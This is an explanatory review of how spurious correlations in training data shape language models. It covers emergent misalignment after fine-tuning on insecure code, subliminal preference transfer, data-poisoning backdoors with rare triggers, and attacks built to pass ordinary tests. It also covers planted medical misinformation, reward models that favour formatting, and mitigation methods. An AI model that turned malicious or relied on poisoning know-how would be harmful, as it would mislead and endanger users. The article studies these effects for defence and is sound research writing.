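A model could fit the insecure code by learning a narrow rule, such as "write flawed Python", or by becoming generally malicious, since both make the flawed code more likely. One explanation of emergent misalignment is that the model already has a representation of malicious characters from pretraining, so making that representation more active is an easy way to lower the loss.

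Wang and colleagues found direct evidence for such a representation using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that separates a model's internal activity into components that people can try to interpret. One component, which was most active on text quoting morally questionable characters, became more active in every misaligned model. Adding it to the original GPT-4o's activity produced malicious answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned models' activity suppressed such answers.

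This is good evidence that the component controls the behaviour, but not that training favours it because it is easier to learn than a narrow rule. In a simple linear model, training uses a broad feature even if it isn't easier to learn. As with a cue and a core feature, the first gradient step divides the change in the output between the narrow and broad features in proportion to the squares of their strengths. If the narrow feature is twice as strong, it supplies four-fifths of the change and the broad feature supplies one-fifth. The broad feature's share also affects inputs unrelated to code wherever that feature is active. Gradient descent uses every feature that reduces the error, so some spillover occurs even when the narrow rule fits better.

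This account implies that the task and the broad trait develop together, which seems to conflict with Schreiber and Goldstein's finding that the models had learned an average of 93% of the coding task at the last checkpoint before misalignment was detectable. But an output that starts out very unlikely can gain strength for a long time before anyone sees it. Similarly, when Wang and colleagues varied the proportion of bad data, they found that the malicious component was already more active when 5% of the training examples were bad, although the model's misalignment score was still zero.

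Evidence for the account also comes from reinforcement learning. Wang and colleagues trained OpenAI's o3-mini by rewarding incorrect answers, so the model received only a score and no text written by a misaligned model. It still became misaligned, so the effect doesn't depend on subtle hints in the wording of the training examples.

### Old bird names

Fine-tuning on harmless data can also change a model's apparent identity. In late 2025, Betley and colleagues described what they called weird generalization. Models fine-tuned on 19th-century bird names sometimes adopted the persona of someone from that century. The broad-trait account fits this case well, since old bird names presumably occur in pretraining data alongside many other features of old texts.

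A model can use old words without adopting a 19th-century persona, so *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) tests for the persona with questions about the current year, monarch or technology. One criterion is that the model gives a date in the 1800s as the current date, so a refusal to answer doesn't meet it.

### Preferences passed on through numbers

Subliminal learning is a stranger form of spillover, because the training data appears unrelated to the behaviour it changes. In a 2025 study, Cloud and colleagues told a model to love a particular animal, then had it continue sequences of random numbers. They removed anything that referred to the animal and fine-tuned a second model on the numbers. The second model became more likely to name that animal as its favourite.

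Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the experiment with 10,000 examples per student. They also trained a control student on numbers from a teacher without the instruction. The result held in Qwen2.5 7B and, more weakly, in Gemma 3 4B. In the strongest case, Qwen named Donald Trump as its favourite politician in about 78% of responses, compared with 0.06% for the control.

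But the effect was nearly absent in Ministral 8B, and Qwen became less likely to name elephants, dogs and tigers after training on numbers from teacher models that favored those animals. The training also disrupted Qwen's answers more generally, and only about half of its responses to questions about animals were valid, compared with 99% for the control.

A preference acquired through subliminal learning may appear mainly when the prompt matches the one used in training. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen on numbers generated by a teacher model with a preference for wolves, and began every example with Qwen's standard system prompt. When tested with the same system prompt, the trained model mentioned wolves in up to 50% of its answers, compared with 9% before training. With no system prompt, it mentioned them in at most about 13%.

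For wolves and other animals, most of the effect depended on changes the adapter made while processing the word "Qwen" in the system prompt. This word had appeared in every training example, so it had become a cue. A developer who tested the student without its usual prompt could easily conclude that there was no effect.

Nief and colleagues also found that the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights instead of a LoRA adapter, and they concluded that it was an artefact of LoRA. That conclusion looks too strong, because Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, produced the effect by training all the weights of a small model, Pythia 160M, with plain gradient descent. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) also reports transfer without LoRA, using a stronger method of giving the teacher its preference.

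### Whether teacher and student must start from the same weights

Cloud and colleagues explained subliminal learning by shared initialisation, meaning that the teacher and student start with the same weights. The teacher's preference comes from a small change to those weights, which also affects the numbers it writes. A gradient step that makes the student's numbers more like the teacher's therefore also moves the student's weights towards the teacher's. They proved this under certain conditions, and in their experiments, students with a different base model from the teacher's mostly did not pick up the preference.

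Tang and colleagues tested the explanation with models that share only part of their history. They trained many students on numbers from teachers that preferred a particular animal, and counted the runs in which a student gave that animal a higher probability than every control student did. The last column shows how much the animal's probability rose in those runs.

| Teacher and student | Runs that beat every control | Median rise in those runs, percentage points |
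|---|---|---|
| Pythia, same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia, same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia, different initial weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Pythia, both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| OLMo, same model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo, same initial weights, different corpus | 37% | 2.1 |
| OLMo, different initial weights, same corpus | 48% | 3.4 |
| OLMo, both different | 37% | 2.5 |

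Transfer therefore doesn't require shared initial weights, but it is far weaker between models that are not identical. In OLMo, sharing a corpus helped more than sharing initial weights. These models are small, with at most about a billion weights, but larger ones show a similar gap. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) used a million number sequences from a Qwen teacher with a preference for cats. A Qwen student trained on them named cats in 57% to 80% of its answers, while a Llama student did so in only a few percent.

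The transfer of skills also depends on whether the teacher and student share a model. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), text from a teacher that had learned to count letters raised the score of a student built on the same model by at least 16.8 percentage points. A student from a different model family scored 9.5%, about the same as its control (9.3%).

Some of the signal may simply be how often each number appears. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes one proposed mechanism, in which raising the probability of "owl" also raises that of certain numbers, such as "087", because the model's representations of the two are entangled. To test how much of the preference number frequencies could carry, Tang and colleagues replaced each number with a random draw that matched the teacher's frequencies and ignored everything else in the sequence. These random sequences produced 40% to 92%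 of the original transfer in Pythia, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo.

Entanglement would also explain why students can acquire a preference other than the teacher's. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), students often came to prefer traits related to the teacher's, sometimes more strongly than the teacher's own. Nief and colleagues noticed that students of teachers that preferred wolves often named the wolverine.

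### The objection that these datasets aren't small

Most of these studies used thousands of examples that all pointed the same way, so they may show how broad an effect can be without showing that a model can learn it from very few examples. This limitation largely holds for emergent misalignment. In the two models where Schreiber and Goldstein found a consistent effect, the last checkpoint without detectable misalignment came after 8 to 24 steps of 128 examples each, or about 1,000 to 3,000 examples of insecure code.

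Diluting the bad data also reduced misalignment. When Wang and colleagues mixed correct and incorrect answers in datasets of 6,000 examples, they observed misalignment once 1,500 of the health answers (25%) or 4,500 of the code answers (75%) were bad. Correct answers to similar questions are counterexamples to the idea that the assistant is malicious. Because the dataset size was fixed, the number and share of bad answers rose together, so the experiment can't show which mattered. The malicious component was already more active at 5% bad data, or 300 examples, so the model can begin to change well before misalignment appears in its answers.

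A model can need far fewer distinct examples than exposures. In one experiment, Tang and colleagues trained student models on the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, instead of on text it had written. A few hundred distinct texts, each used several times, produced about 90% as much transfer as 20,000 texts. But each token in those texts carries far more information about the teacher than an ordinary training token, so a few hundred ordinary documents might produce much less transfer.

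The priming experiments are the clearest exception to the objection, because a single text began to affect unrelated statements after three exposures. But those statements shared the text's theme, and the experiments did not test the model's general character. Tülu 3 falls between the two extremes, having learned to reject true claims from about 250 corrections of false ones. These cases are consistent with wider spillover requiring more examples, but they differ in too many other ways to establish it. A direct test would add bad examples to the same dataset one at a time and, after each addition, measure the model's answers to closely related and distant questions.

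## What follows for models trained on noisy or misleading text

Developers train language models on far more text than anyone can check. This and the findings on sample efficiency suggest a safety argument with four premises.

1. A model can learn some associations from few examples.
2. The training loss does not mark an association as accidental or false.
3. A large corpus contains many accidental or false associations, and some appear often enough for a model to learn them.
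4. Ordinary tests miss the resulting faults, because the test data either share the correlation or lack the cue.

If all four hold, deployed models behave badly under particular conditions that their developers don't know about.

The smallest example counts come from conspicuous cues and repeated exposure. The networks that learned from three marked digits saw each one 70 times, whereas recall of facts from real text improves gradually over hundreds of mentions. The claim that a few examples are enough is therefore weaker for real text, but it still holds, because a few hundred documents are a tiny part of a web corpus.

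The claim about the loss also has an exception, because training on varied text corrects associations that don't hold elsewhere in the corpus. The argument therefore depends heavily on how many associations have no counterexamples in the corpus and how often each one appears.

### How many accidental links chance can supply

Suppose a corpus contains ten million rare cues, such as names and odd phrases, and each document containing one is equally likely to be favourable or unfavourable in tone. Multiplying the number of cues that appear in k documents by 2^(1−k), the chance of agreement given earlier, gives the expected number that always appear with the same tone.

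| Documents containing each cue | Expected number of cues with only one tone |
|---|---|
| 10 | about 20,000 |
| 20 | about 19 |
| 30 | 0.02 |

Chance produces many perfect correlations among cues that appear in ten documents each, but practically none among cues that appear in a few hundred. Imperfect correlations also weaken as the count grows, and a cue that appears in 250 documents will typically be within about 3 percentage points of an even split. Coincidental correlations in pretraining are therefore common mainly at counts where a model learns little. Fine-tuning is more vulnerable to them because its datasets are small and training often passes over the same data several times.

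But many spurious links have systematic causes. Websites copy one another, a prolific source can repeat a stylistic habit, and the people who build a dataset may write all the examples of one kind in the same way. For example, the 250 or so corrections that taught Tülu 3 to reject true claims were as consistent as a deliberate attack, though nobody intended one. The premise about large corpora therefore holds much better for systematic errors than for coincidences.

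### An attacker's cue and an accidental one

An attacker can choose a rare trigger and always pair it with the same behaviour, so that the training data contains almost no counterexamples. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley et al., 2025) describes early attacks that inserted a string such as "cf" for this purpose. Accidental cues seldom meet these conditions, because they are more likely to be ordinary words or names that other documents use in other ways.

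Attackers do have to get their text into the corpus, and Graf and colleagues estimate that only 0.13% of attempts to do this by posting comments would succeed. Some attacks also use a sentence's syntax as the trigger instead of a rare string, or target every text on a subject such as politics. Clean data is more likely to contain counterexamples to these triggers than to rare strings.

Fendley and colleagues list several measures of a successful attack, including that the poisoned model should perform like the original on clean data. Researchers therefore design attacks to pass ordinary tests. Nobody designs accidental faults to pass those tests, so results on backdoors probably exaggerate how often accidental faults go unnoticed.

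The form of deliberate data poisoning most like an accidental spurious correlation is a clean-label attack, in which a human reviewer would judge every planted example to be correctly labeled. The marked digits met this condition. Searching a dataset for wrong labels would not reveal the attack or the accidental correlation.

### Medical misinformation in a small share of the text

In a study published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, Alber and colleagues planted false medical articles in the Pile, an open training corpus. According to TechSpot, a technology news site, they chose 60 topics, mentioned more than 14 million times in the Pile, from general medicine, neurosurgery and medications. They replaced 0.5% or 1% of the relevant text in one of the three fields with misinformation written by GPT-3.5. Models trained on the altered data produced more misinformation on the targeted topics and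 more harmful content on other medical subjects.

When the team lowered the share to 0.001% of the training data, over 7% of the model's answers contained incorrect information, TechSpot reports. The article gives no error rate for a model trained on the original corpus, which would also make mistakes, so the 7% doesn't measure the damage. NYU Langone, the medical centre where the team works, says the risk of medical harm was significantly greater at this share.

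The study is evidence that a small share of false text can do harm, but it doesn't show that a few articles are enough, because even 0.001% of a large training set can be a lot of text. The researchers estimated that a similar attack on the largest Llama 2 model, which trained on 2 trillion tokens, would need 40,000 articles, which would cost under $100 to generate. At 0.001%, those articles would contain 20 million tokens, nearly 50 times as many as the 250 documents that gave much smaller models a backdoor.

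Millions of accurate mentions of a medical topic may not outweigh false claims about it, because most medical text doesn't contradict any particular falsehood. NYU Langone gives the example of a fabricated study on the safety of opening a patient's skull without anaesthesia, and presumably few real articles contain a statement that this is unsafe. As with Boeing and Airbus, training data can include a lot of text about a subject without including counterexamples to a specific claim about it.

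The poisoned models did about as well as the controls on five medical benchmarks, so good scores did not rule out false statements. In a simulation, the team caught 91.9% of the malicious content by checking the models' answers against a database of known medical relationships.

### Claims that the text itself calls false

Some falsehoods in a corpus come with a warning, as in fact-checks and fiction, but the warning may not be enough to stop a model from learning them. In next-token training, the model still has to predict every word of a false claim that follows "The document below is false", and each gradient step makes those words more probable.

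A model could in principle learn to predict the claim only after a warning. Allen-Zhu and Li's models, for example, used a special token to tell useful biographies from junk. But the models that learned the invented capitals barely distinguished "is" from "is not", which suggests a denial can make little difference.

In informal experiments, gabeorosan, a pseudonymous LessWrong writer, followed up a recent paper on "negation neglect" by fine-tuning a model on false claims with different framings. Stating plainly that the document was false had little effect on whether the model adopted the claims. The model adopted them significantly less when the text attributed them to a known fiction author or quoted a credible expert who denied them. The writer guesses that models handle framings that are common in their training data better than a bare negation. These are one person's unreviewed runs,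 so the ranking of the framings is tentative.

A model that repeats a false claim might still mark it as false in its internal activity. Researchers writing on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog tested this with truth probes, which are classifiers trained to tell true statements from false ones based on that activity. They implanted false facts by fine-tuning on synthetic documents, and the standard probes classified those facts as true.

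These probes classified a false fact as true even when it was merely stated in the prompt, so that result is weak evidence of a lasting belief. The team also built more demanding probes by including some implanted facts in their training data. With those, the plausibility of the false fact seemed to matter.

The clearest test of such warnings outside the laboratory used an invented disease, "bixonimania", an eye condition supposedly linked to computer screens. Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher in Sweden, and her team made it up, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*. In early 2024 they put out two blog posts and two research reports about it. They stated in at least one report that the entire paper was made up, and in the papers they thanked colleagues at the Starship Enterprise.

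By April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot was calling bixonimania a rare condition, and Google's Gemini was attributing it to blue light. Some of these answers were to questions that named the disease, but others were to questions about discoloured eyelids.

This shows that commercial chatbots repeated a claim that its own source disclaimed. They may not have learned the claim from four documents in training, because a chatbot can also search the web and add the pages it finds to its prompt. The gap of a few months makes search the more likely explanation.

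An attacker who can add text to a model's prompt doesn't need the model to learn anything from poisoned training data. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II*, a guide to clinical use, argues that for tools that retrieve documents or act as agents, hostile instructions in a retrieved page are often a more pressing risk than data poisoning.

### Reward models that learn to favour lists

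Developers also train models on human feedback. People, or another model, compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns from their choices to score answers. The developers then train the chatbot to produce answers that score highly. If the reward model wrongly treats a cue as a sign of quality, this training rewards the chatbot for producing that cue.

In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) measured how little biased feedback it takes to create such a cue. They started with about 71,600 comparisons, removed every example with lists or bold text, and added a small number of pairs in which only the preferred answer had such formatting. They trained a reward model based on Llama 3 8B for one pass, so it processed each added pair once.

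The researchers then tested the model on 200 pairs of answers that differed only in formatting. A model with no formatting bias would choose the formatted version about 50% of the time. The approximate counts below come from applying the percentages to 71,600 comparisons.

| Biased pairs added | Prefers bold text | Prefers lists |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% (about 100) | 61.0% | 71.5% |
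| 0.35% (about 250) | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% (about 500) | 88.0% | 77.5% |
| 1.40% (about 1,000) | not reported | 79.5% |

About a hundred training pairs raised the preference for lists by 20 points. The rise for bold text with the same number of training pairs is small enough to be chance in a test of 200 pairs, but the rise with 500 training pairs is too large to be chance.

These low counts depend on the experiment's design. The team had removed the other examples with the same formatting, so the added pairs were the only evidence about lists, even though they made up less than 1% of the data. Ordinary feedback also includes bad answers with lists and good answers without them, which would weaken the preference for lists.

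Ordinary feedback can favor longer answers, though. In one set of human comparisons, the preferred answers averaged 192 words and the rejected ones 160. In a set that GPT-4 judged, the averages were 325 and 239. Longer answers may be better, so this difference alone doesn't prove a spurious preference.

The test with identical content provides stronger evidence. GPT-4 Turbo preferred the version with bold text 89.5% of the time and the version with emojis 86.75%. Formatting sometimes makes an answer easier to read, so 50% may not be the right target for bold text or lists. Such a strong preference for emojis, which the human judges didn't share, is harder to defend. Zhang and colleagues also found cases in which GPT-4 chose a worse answer because it had better formatting, though they don't say how common these were.

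Correcting a reward model for some biases can leave others in place. After researchers retrained one open reward model to reduce several biases, its preference for bold text fell from 95.5% to 77.5%, but its preference for lists rose from 68.5% to 84%.

Training a chatbot on the reward model's scores made the bias worse. The team generated five answers to each of 59,000 prompts, ranked them with a reward model, and trained Llama 3 on the highest- and lowest-ranked answers to each prompt. Llama 3 already used lists and bold text often, and it used them more after training. This happened even with the reward model that had received no biased pairs, perhaps because that model still slightly favoured bold text. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the bias grew because changing an answer's format is easier than improving its content.

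Their models are now more than two years old, but formatting cues have persisted in later training pipelines. In a similar case from 2026, LaTeX notation in the prompt led Tülu 3 to use an unavailable software package. Formatting was the cue in that case, whereas in the earlier models it was the behaviour that earned a reward.

### Confident wrong answers from co-occurrence

A hallucination is a plausible but false answer that a model states as fact. Many methods for detecting hallucinations assume that a model is less confident when it guesses. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) shows why this assumption fails when the guess follows a strong correlation.

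In one study, researchers invented 20,000 people with names, birthplaces, employers and other attributes. With probability ρ, a person's surname determined an attribute, and otherwise the attribute was random. The researchers trained GPT-2-style models on biographies of 10,000 of these people, each in 50 wordings. They then took 2,000 people from the training data, changed their middle names to create people who were not in the dataset, and asked the models where both groups were born. A detector had to separate recalled answers from made-up ones.

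The detectors included measures of the model's uncertainty about each token and classifiers that use its internal activity. Some worked well when surnames carried no information, but at ρ = 0.9 most did not keep a reasonable level of precision. Detection also failed at high ρ when the team added the invented people to SmolLM2, an existing model with 1.7 billion weights.

A little arithmetic explains the failure. Suppose that there are 100 possible birthplaces. The best guess for an unknown person is the place linked to the surname, and it has probability

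ρ + (1 − ρ) / 100.

| ρ | Probability of the best guess |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 0.5 | 50.5% |
| 0.9 | 90.1% |

A detector that flags every answer with a probability below 80% catches the guesses in the first two rows but misses those in the last row, where the model's guesses look much like memorized answers.

That confidence isn't necessarily a mistake. If new people follow the same pattern, the guess at ρ = 0.9 is right about nine times in ten. Wang and colleagues count every answer about a nonexistent person as a hallucination, so their detectors failed to tell recall from inference, not necessarily true answers from false ones. The harm falls on the exceptions, such as a person with a Russian surname who was born in Brazil.

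The team also tried refusal fine-tuning, which trains a model to answer "I don't know" to questions about unknown people. As ρ rose, the models refused fewer questions about unknown people and gave fewer correct answers about known ones. The loss of accuracy is surprising, because a stronger pattern should make the answers easier to guess. Models with a billion weights did no better than models with 100 million.

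The effect also appeared when the cue was not a surname but the wording of the question, which correlated with the attribute it asked about. One detector, based on perplexity, separated the two groups almost perfectly when there was no such correlation but did far worse as the correlation grew stronger.

Wang and colleagues also prove a related result for kernel regression, a method that predicts a label from similar training examples. In some regions of their simplified data, labels follow a pattern 99% of the time, and in the rest they are random. When the method fits every training example exactly, its confidence in new inputs approaches 0.98 where there is a pattern and 0 where there is none, given enough data and certain technical conditions. A confidence threshold can then filter out guesses about random labels but not guesses that follow the pattern. A learner that only memorised its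 examples would avoid this problem, but it could not generalise. The theorem extends to very wide networks trained in an idealised way, so for real transformers it is more an analogy than a proof.

To test real models, the team used SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. They estimated the strength of an association by how often the things named in the question and in the model's answer appear in the same Wikipedia articles. Confidence rose with this overlap in the models they tested, including GPT-5. In two open models with 20 billion and 30 billion weights, detectors did worse as the overlap grew, and most were barely better than guessing in the highest-overlap group.

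This evidence is weaker than that from the controlled experiment. Correct answers often share articles with the question too, so overlap measures useful associations as well as spurious ones. Some of the rise in confidence could therefore come from questions that the models answered correctly.

One error suggests how the mechanism might work. When asked which academic society elected the computer scientist Sarita Vikram Adve in 2020, a model answered the Association for Computing Machinery instead of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. The phrase "computer scientist" overlapped more with the wrong answer (0.0785) than with the right one (0.0099). Wang and colleagues conclude that the general association between computer scientists and the Association for Computing Machinery overrode the specific fact about Adve. But Adve's name also overlapped more with the wrong answer (0.0006 versus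 0.0002), so her occupation may not have been the only cue.

### Why ordinary tests miss these faults

Developers usually measure accuracy on held-out data, examples set aside from the same source as the training data. If the source contains a spurious correlation, the held-out data contain it too, so a model that relies on it can score well. In the surname example, a model that used only the surname would score about 90% on new people from the same population.

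Random test sets are often too small to include rare cues. If a cue appears in one text in 100,000, a test set of 10,000 texts has only about a 10% chance of including it, and a wrong answer on one such text would lower accuracy by just 0.01 percentage points. A test set would need about 300,000 texts to have a 95% chance of including the cue. If only an attacker uses the cue, even a very large random sample of ordinary text will not contain it.

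Besides measuring held-out accuracy, developers write difficult prompts, run programs that search for failures, and learn from users' complaints. Murray and colleagues found their examples with such a program, so these searches can work. But whoever writes a targeted test needs some idea of the cue or the bad behaviour, and a search covers only the prompts it generates. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* recommends several kinds of check for medical systems, including tests with adversarial misinformation, because good benchmark scores alone can't show that a model is safe.

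### Which harms have appeared in deployed systems

Several faults of this kind have appeared in commercial models that researchers didn't modify. GPT-4 Turbo favoured formatting when it judged answers, and Claude Haiku 4.5 rejected a correct sum. Chatbots presented bixonimania as real, and GPT-5's confidence rose with co-occurrence. Outsiders don't know which training examples, if any, caused each fault.

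The evidence for more serious harms (backdoors, planted medical falsehoods and emergent misalignment) comes from models that researchers trained or fine-tuned to study them. These experiments show that training data can cause such harms, but they don't measure how often ordinary noise does.

The conclusion that deployed models have unknown conditional behaviours therefore survives, at least for mild faults, and systematic patterns in the data are a likely source. The four premises don't support a stronger conclusion, that a few stray texts have left dangerous behaviours in these models, because they say nothing about how serious a fault is. The expected harm from a fault over a period of use is roughly

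number of times the cue appears × probability of the bad output when it does × cost of that output.

An accidental link to a rare name causes few errors because the name seldom comes up, and fewer still if the model learned the link weakly. An attacker can cause many more by learning which cue works and supplying it whenever it would do damage. Cues such as list formatting or a common surname come up so often that even a weak association can cause many errors. They also appear often in test data, so a developer who thinks to test the cue apart from the answer it usually accompanies has plenty of examples.

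## How spurious associations can be found and reduced

A developer who knows which cue a model relies on can usually reduce that reliance. This is harder when the cue is unknown. Most of the available methods are designed for cues that appear in much of the training data, and few studies have tried them on a cue that appears in only a handful of examples.

### When the developer knows the cue

A known cue divides a dataset into groups, one for each combination of cue and label. Waterbirds, the dataset that Sagawa and colleagues used, has four groups because landbirds and waterbirds each appear on both land and water backgrounds. Most of the birds appear on the matching background.

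The table below shows how average accuracy can hide a failure in one group. Each group's share is close to its share in the Waterbirds training set. The accuracies are invented, but they agree with the average accuracy of 98.1% and worst-group accuracy of about 75% that *Severing Spurious Correlations with Data Pruning* (Mulchandani and Kim, 2025) reports for an ordinarily trained classifier.

| Group | Share of pictures | Accuracy | Contribution to the average |
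|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 73% | 99.5% | 72.6 points |
| Landbirds on water | 4% | 90% | 3.6 points |
| Waterbirds on land | 1% | 75% | 0.8 points |
| Waterbirds on water | 22% | 96% | 21.1 points |

Worst-group accuracy is the lowest figure in the accuracy column, here 75%. If the classifier misclassified every waterbird on land, its average accuracy would still be 97.4%.

Ordinary training minimises the average loss, in which each group counts in proportion to its share. Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, minimises the loss of whichever group is doing worst. If L_g(w) is the average loss on group g when the model has weights w, the objective is

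minimise over w: the maximum over g of L_g(w).

Suppose that a change to the model's parameters raises the loss on landbirds on land by 0.01 and lowers the loss on waterbirds on land by 0.5. The average loss changes by 0.73 × 0.01 − 0.01 × 0.5 = +0.0023, so ordinary training would not favor the change. Group DRO would favor it, as long as waterbirds on land have the highest loss. In practice, it gives each group a weight in the loss and raises the weights of groups with high loss.

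A simpler method is to balance the groups, either by collecting more counterexamples or by discarding examples from the larger groups. Discarding wastes a lot of data. Of 1,000 pictures with the shares above, only 40 would remain, 10 from each group.

Last-layer retraining makes better use of a small balanced set because the other layers have already been trained on all the data and stay frozen. The cue agrees with the label in only half of the balanced examples, so the first gradient step no longer favours it, while the core feature still predicts the label. Retraining takes little compute because the last layer has few weights, but it works only if the frozen layers already represent the core feature. Researchers also use this method to check which features a network has learned.

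Mulchandani and Kim compare these methods on Waterbirds and on MultiNLI, where the cue is a negation word and the label is contradiction. Each pair of figures in the table gives worst-group accuracy, then average accuracy. The last two methods are for developers who know less about the cue, though both used some group labels in these tests.

| Method | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | Data with group labels |
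|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 74.8%, 98.1% | 65.9%, 82.8% | None |
| Group DRO | 86.0%, 93.2% | 77.7%, 81.4% | Training and validation |
| Last-layer retraining | 90.2%, 97.0% | 71.5%, 82.5% | Training and validation |
| Just Train Twice | 86.7%, 93.3% | 72.6%, 78.6% | Validation |
| Pruning hard examples | 90.9%, 92.5% | 75.9%, 81.1% | Training and validation |

Every method raised worst-group accuracy and lowered average accuracy. Last-layer retraining lowered the average least, but group DRO had higher worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI. The cues in both datasets are common, so these results don't show how well the methods work when a cue is rare.

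### Why group methods fail for a handful of examples

When a cue is rare, the training data often has no examples that pair it with a different label, so the group that would correct the model is empty. In the experiment with marked digits, for example, three zeros carried the mark and no other digit did. A network that treats the mark as a sign of zero therefore gets every group in the training data right. Group DRO then has no badly performing group to improve, and balancing can't enlarge a group that has no members.

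If a few counterexamples exist, a large network may memorise them, as Sagawa and colleagues found when they gave rare groups extra weight. The smallest group also limits the size of a balanced set, so a set built from three counterexamples would be too small to retrain even the last layer reliably.

The developer can instead create the missing examples, though this still requires knowing what the cue is. Adding the mark to three images of each of the other nine digits would make it equally common with all ten labels. That takes only 27 new images, because the number of counterexamples needed depends on the number of bad examples, not on the size of the dataset. This is a prediction from the one-weight model, not an experimental result, but it fits the finding that Tülu 3 rejected true claims less often after training on more examples of them.

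### Inferring the groups from early mistakes

If the cue is unknown, a developer can try to infer the groups from how a network learns. Just Train Twice relies on the network learning examples that fit an easy cue before those that contradict it. The developer trains a first network with strong weight decay, treats the training examples it gets wrong as likely counterexamples, and gives these more weight when training a second network. The training data need no group labels, but the developer still needs a validation set with group labels to choose the settings.

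In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, Fazla and Hashemi (2026) deliberately train a first network to rely on the spurious cue by giving more weight to the examples that are already easy for it. They then freeze this network and train a second one, adding the logarithm of the first network's probabilities to the second network's output.

If the first network gives the right label a probability of 0.9, the combined prediction starts with an error of 0.1. On a counterexample where the first network gives the right label a probability of 0.1, the error starts at 0.9. The second network therefore learns mostly from cases that the cue doesn't explain. Fazla and Hashemi use the two networks to score how hard the cue and the core feature are to learn in each example, then choose a subset of the data. Training an ordinary classifier on 10% of Waterbirds,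 selected this way, raised its worst-group accuracy by 11.33 points. The method requires training two extra networks.

Their analysis also indicates when such methods should work. Let α be the share of examples in which the cue agrees with the label, and let β_s and β_c be the strengths of the cue and the core feature. The network learns the cue first if

β_s × (2α − 1) > β_c.

The cue has to be about 1.1 times as strong as the core feature at α = 0.95, and 10 times as strong at α = 0.55. This analysis assumes that every example contains either the cue or its opposite, as every bird image has a background, so it doesn't cover a mark that appears on only three digits.

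Mulchandani and Kim show that inferring groups can fail even when the cue is common. They trained a classifier to distinguish men from women in photographs of celebrities, with eyeglasses on 10% of the men and none of the women. This significantly reduced accuracy on women with glasses. But the network's early mistakes didn't reveal which pictures had glasses, even when half of the men wore them. Glasses alone can't classify most of the pictures, so the network never goes through a phase of depending on them.

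Another approach removes weights instead of selecting examples. *Out of Spuriousity* (2024) uses clusters in the network's internal representations to search for a part of the network that depends less on the cue. In a test where the network predicted hair colour and gender was the cue, removing 40% to 50% of the weights worked best, while removing more than 70% lowered accuracy for all groups.

### Pruning the examples that sustain a correlation

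Mulchandani and Kim also found that networks learn a cue far more from some examples than from others. They ranked CIFAR10 images by how wrong a network was about each one early in training. They then added a line to 100 images from one class, which is 2% of that class and 0.2% of the training data, and tested networks trained on the altered data by adding the line to images from a second class.

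The networks misclassified almost none of the marked test images when the 100 marked training images were the easiest in their class, but nearly all of them when the training images were the hardest. The cue and the number of examples were the same in both cases, so the number alone can be a poor guide to whether a network will learn a correlation.

The one-weight rule suggests why. The core feature soon produces the right answer on an easy image, leaving little error for the cue to reduce, but on a hard image the cue remains the easiest way to lower the loss. The networks did learn the line from the easy images at first but stopped relying on it in the second half of training.

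This suggests removing the hardest examples in each class before training, which can be done without knowing the cue. In the eyeglasses experiment, removing a small fraction of them improved accuracy on women with glasses. Removing easy examples did not, and even discarding 97% of the easiest pictures with glasses brought no improvement. Removing hard examples also reduced how often a classifier mistook dog sleds for skis, an error caused by the snow and trees in both kinds of picture.

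Pruning the hardest examples from the whole training set works only when the spurious cue is fairly weak. When the cue is strong, examples that fit it are easy to learn, so the hardest examples are mostly counterexamples, which the developer should keep. For Waterbirds and MultiNLI, Mulchandani and Kim therefore used group labels and pruned only within the groups that fit the cue. A developer who doesn't know the cue may not be able to tell whether to prune the whole set or only certain groups.

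Pruning is also less promising for a very rare cue. If three images are marked at random and the mark doesn't make them harder, removing the hardest tenth of the data misses all three about 73% of the time. The experiment with 100 marked images comes closest to a rare cue, but it tested how networks learn the correlation, and the team already knew where the marks were.

In language model pretraining, pruning hard text could also remove valuable knowledge. Like an accidental link, a fact that appears in only a few documents is hard to predict because the model has seen little evidence for it.

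### Paraphrasing, deduplication and differential privacy

A developer can also paraphrase the training text with a language model, without deciding which examples are bad. This removes tokens that add nothing to the meaning, but it requires generating the whole dataset again. *Paraphrasing Away Malicious Tokens*, a workshop paper on the single-token attacks on LoRA described earlier, calls this a partial defence that works against the easy cases. A paraphrase should keep anything that belongs to the content, such as a director's name or a false medical claim, so it can't remove those cues. The experiments on the single-token attacks didn't test rare cues.

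Deduplication removes repeated copies of a text. It should help if hundreds of websites have copied a page that contains a spurious association, since in the experiment by Nagarajan and colleagues, duplicated images made networks rely more on a cue. But it doesn't remove a cue that appears in many different texts, such as planted documents with different wording. It can also remove useful repetition, since models need many exposures to learn facts well.

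Weight decay and input noise only partly reduced the effect of the marked digits, and neither guarantees a limit on what a few examples can do. Differential privacy does. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one example. A training procedure is differentially private with parameter ε if, for every possible set of outcomes S,

P(outcome in S after training on D) ≤ e^ε × P(outcome in S after training on D′).

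Practical versions usually add a small allowance, δ, to the right-hand side. During training, they limit the size of each example's gradient separately and add random noise to the sum, so no single example can move the weights far.

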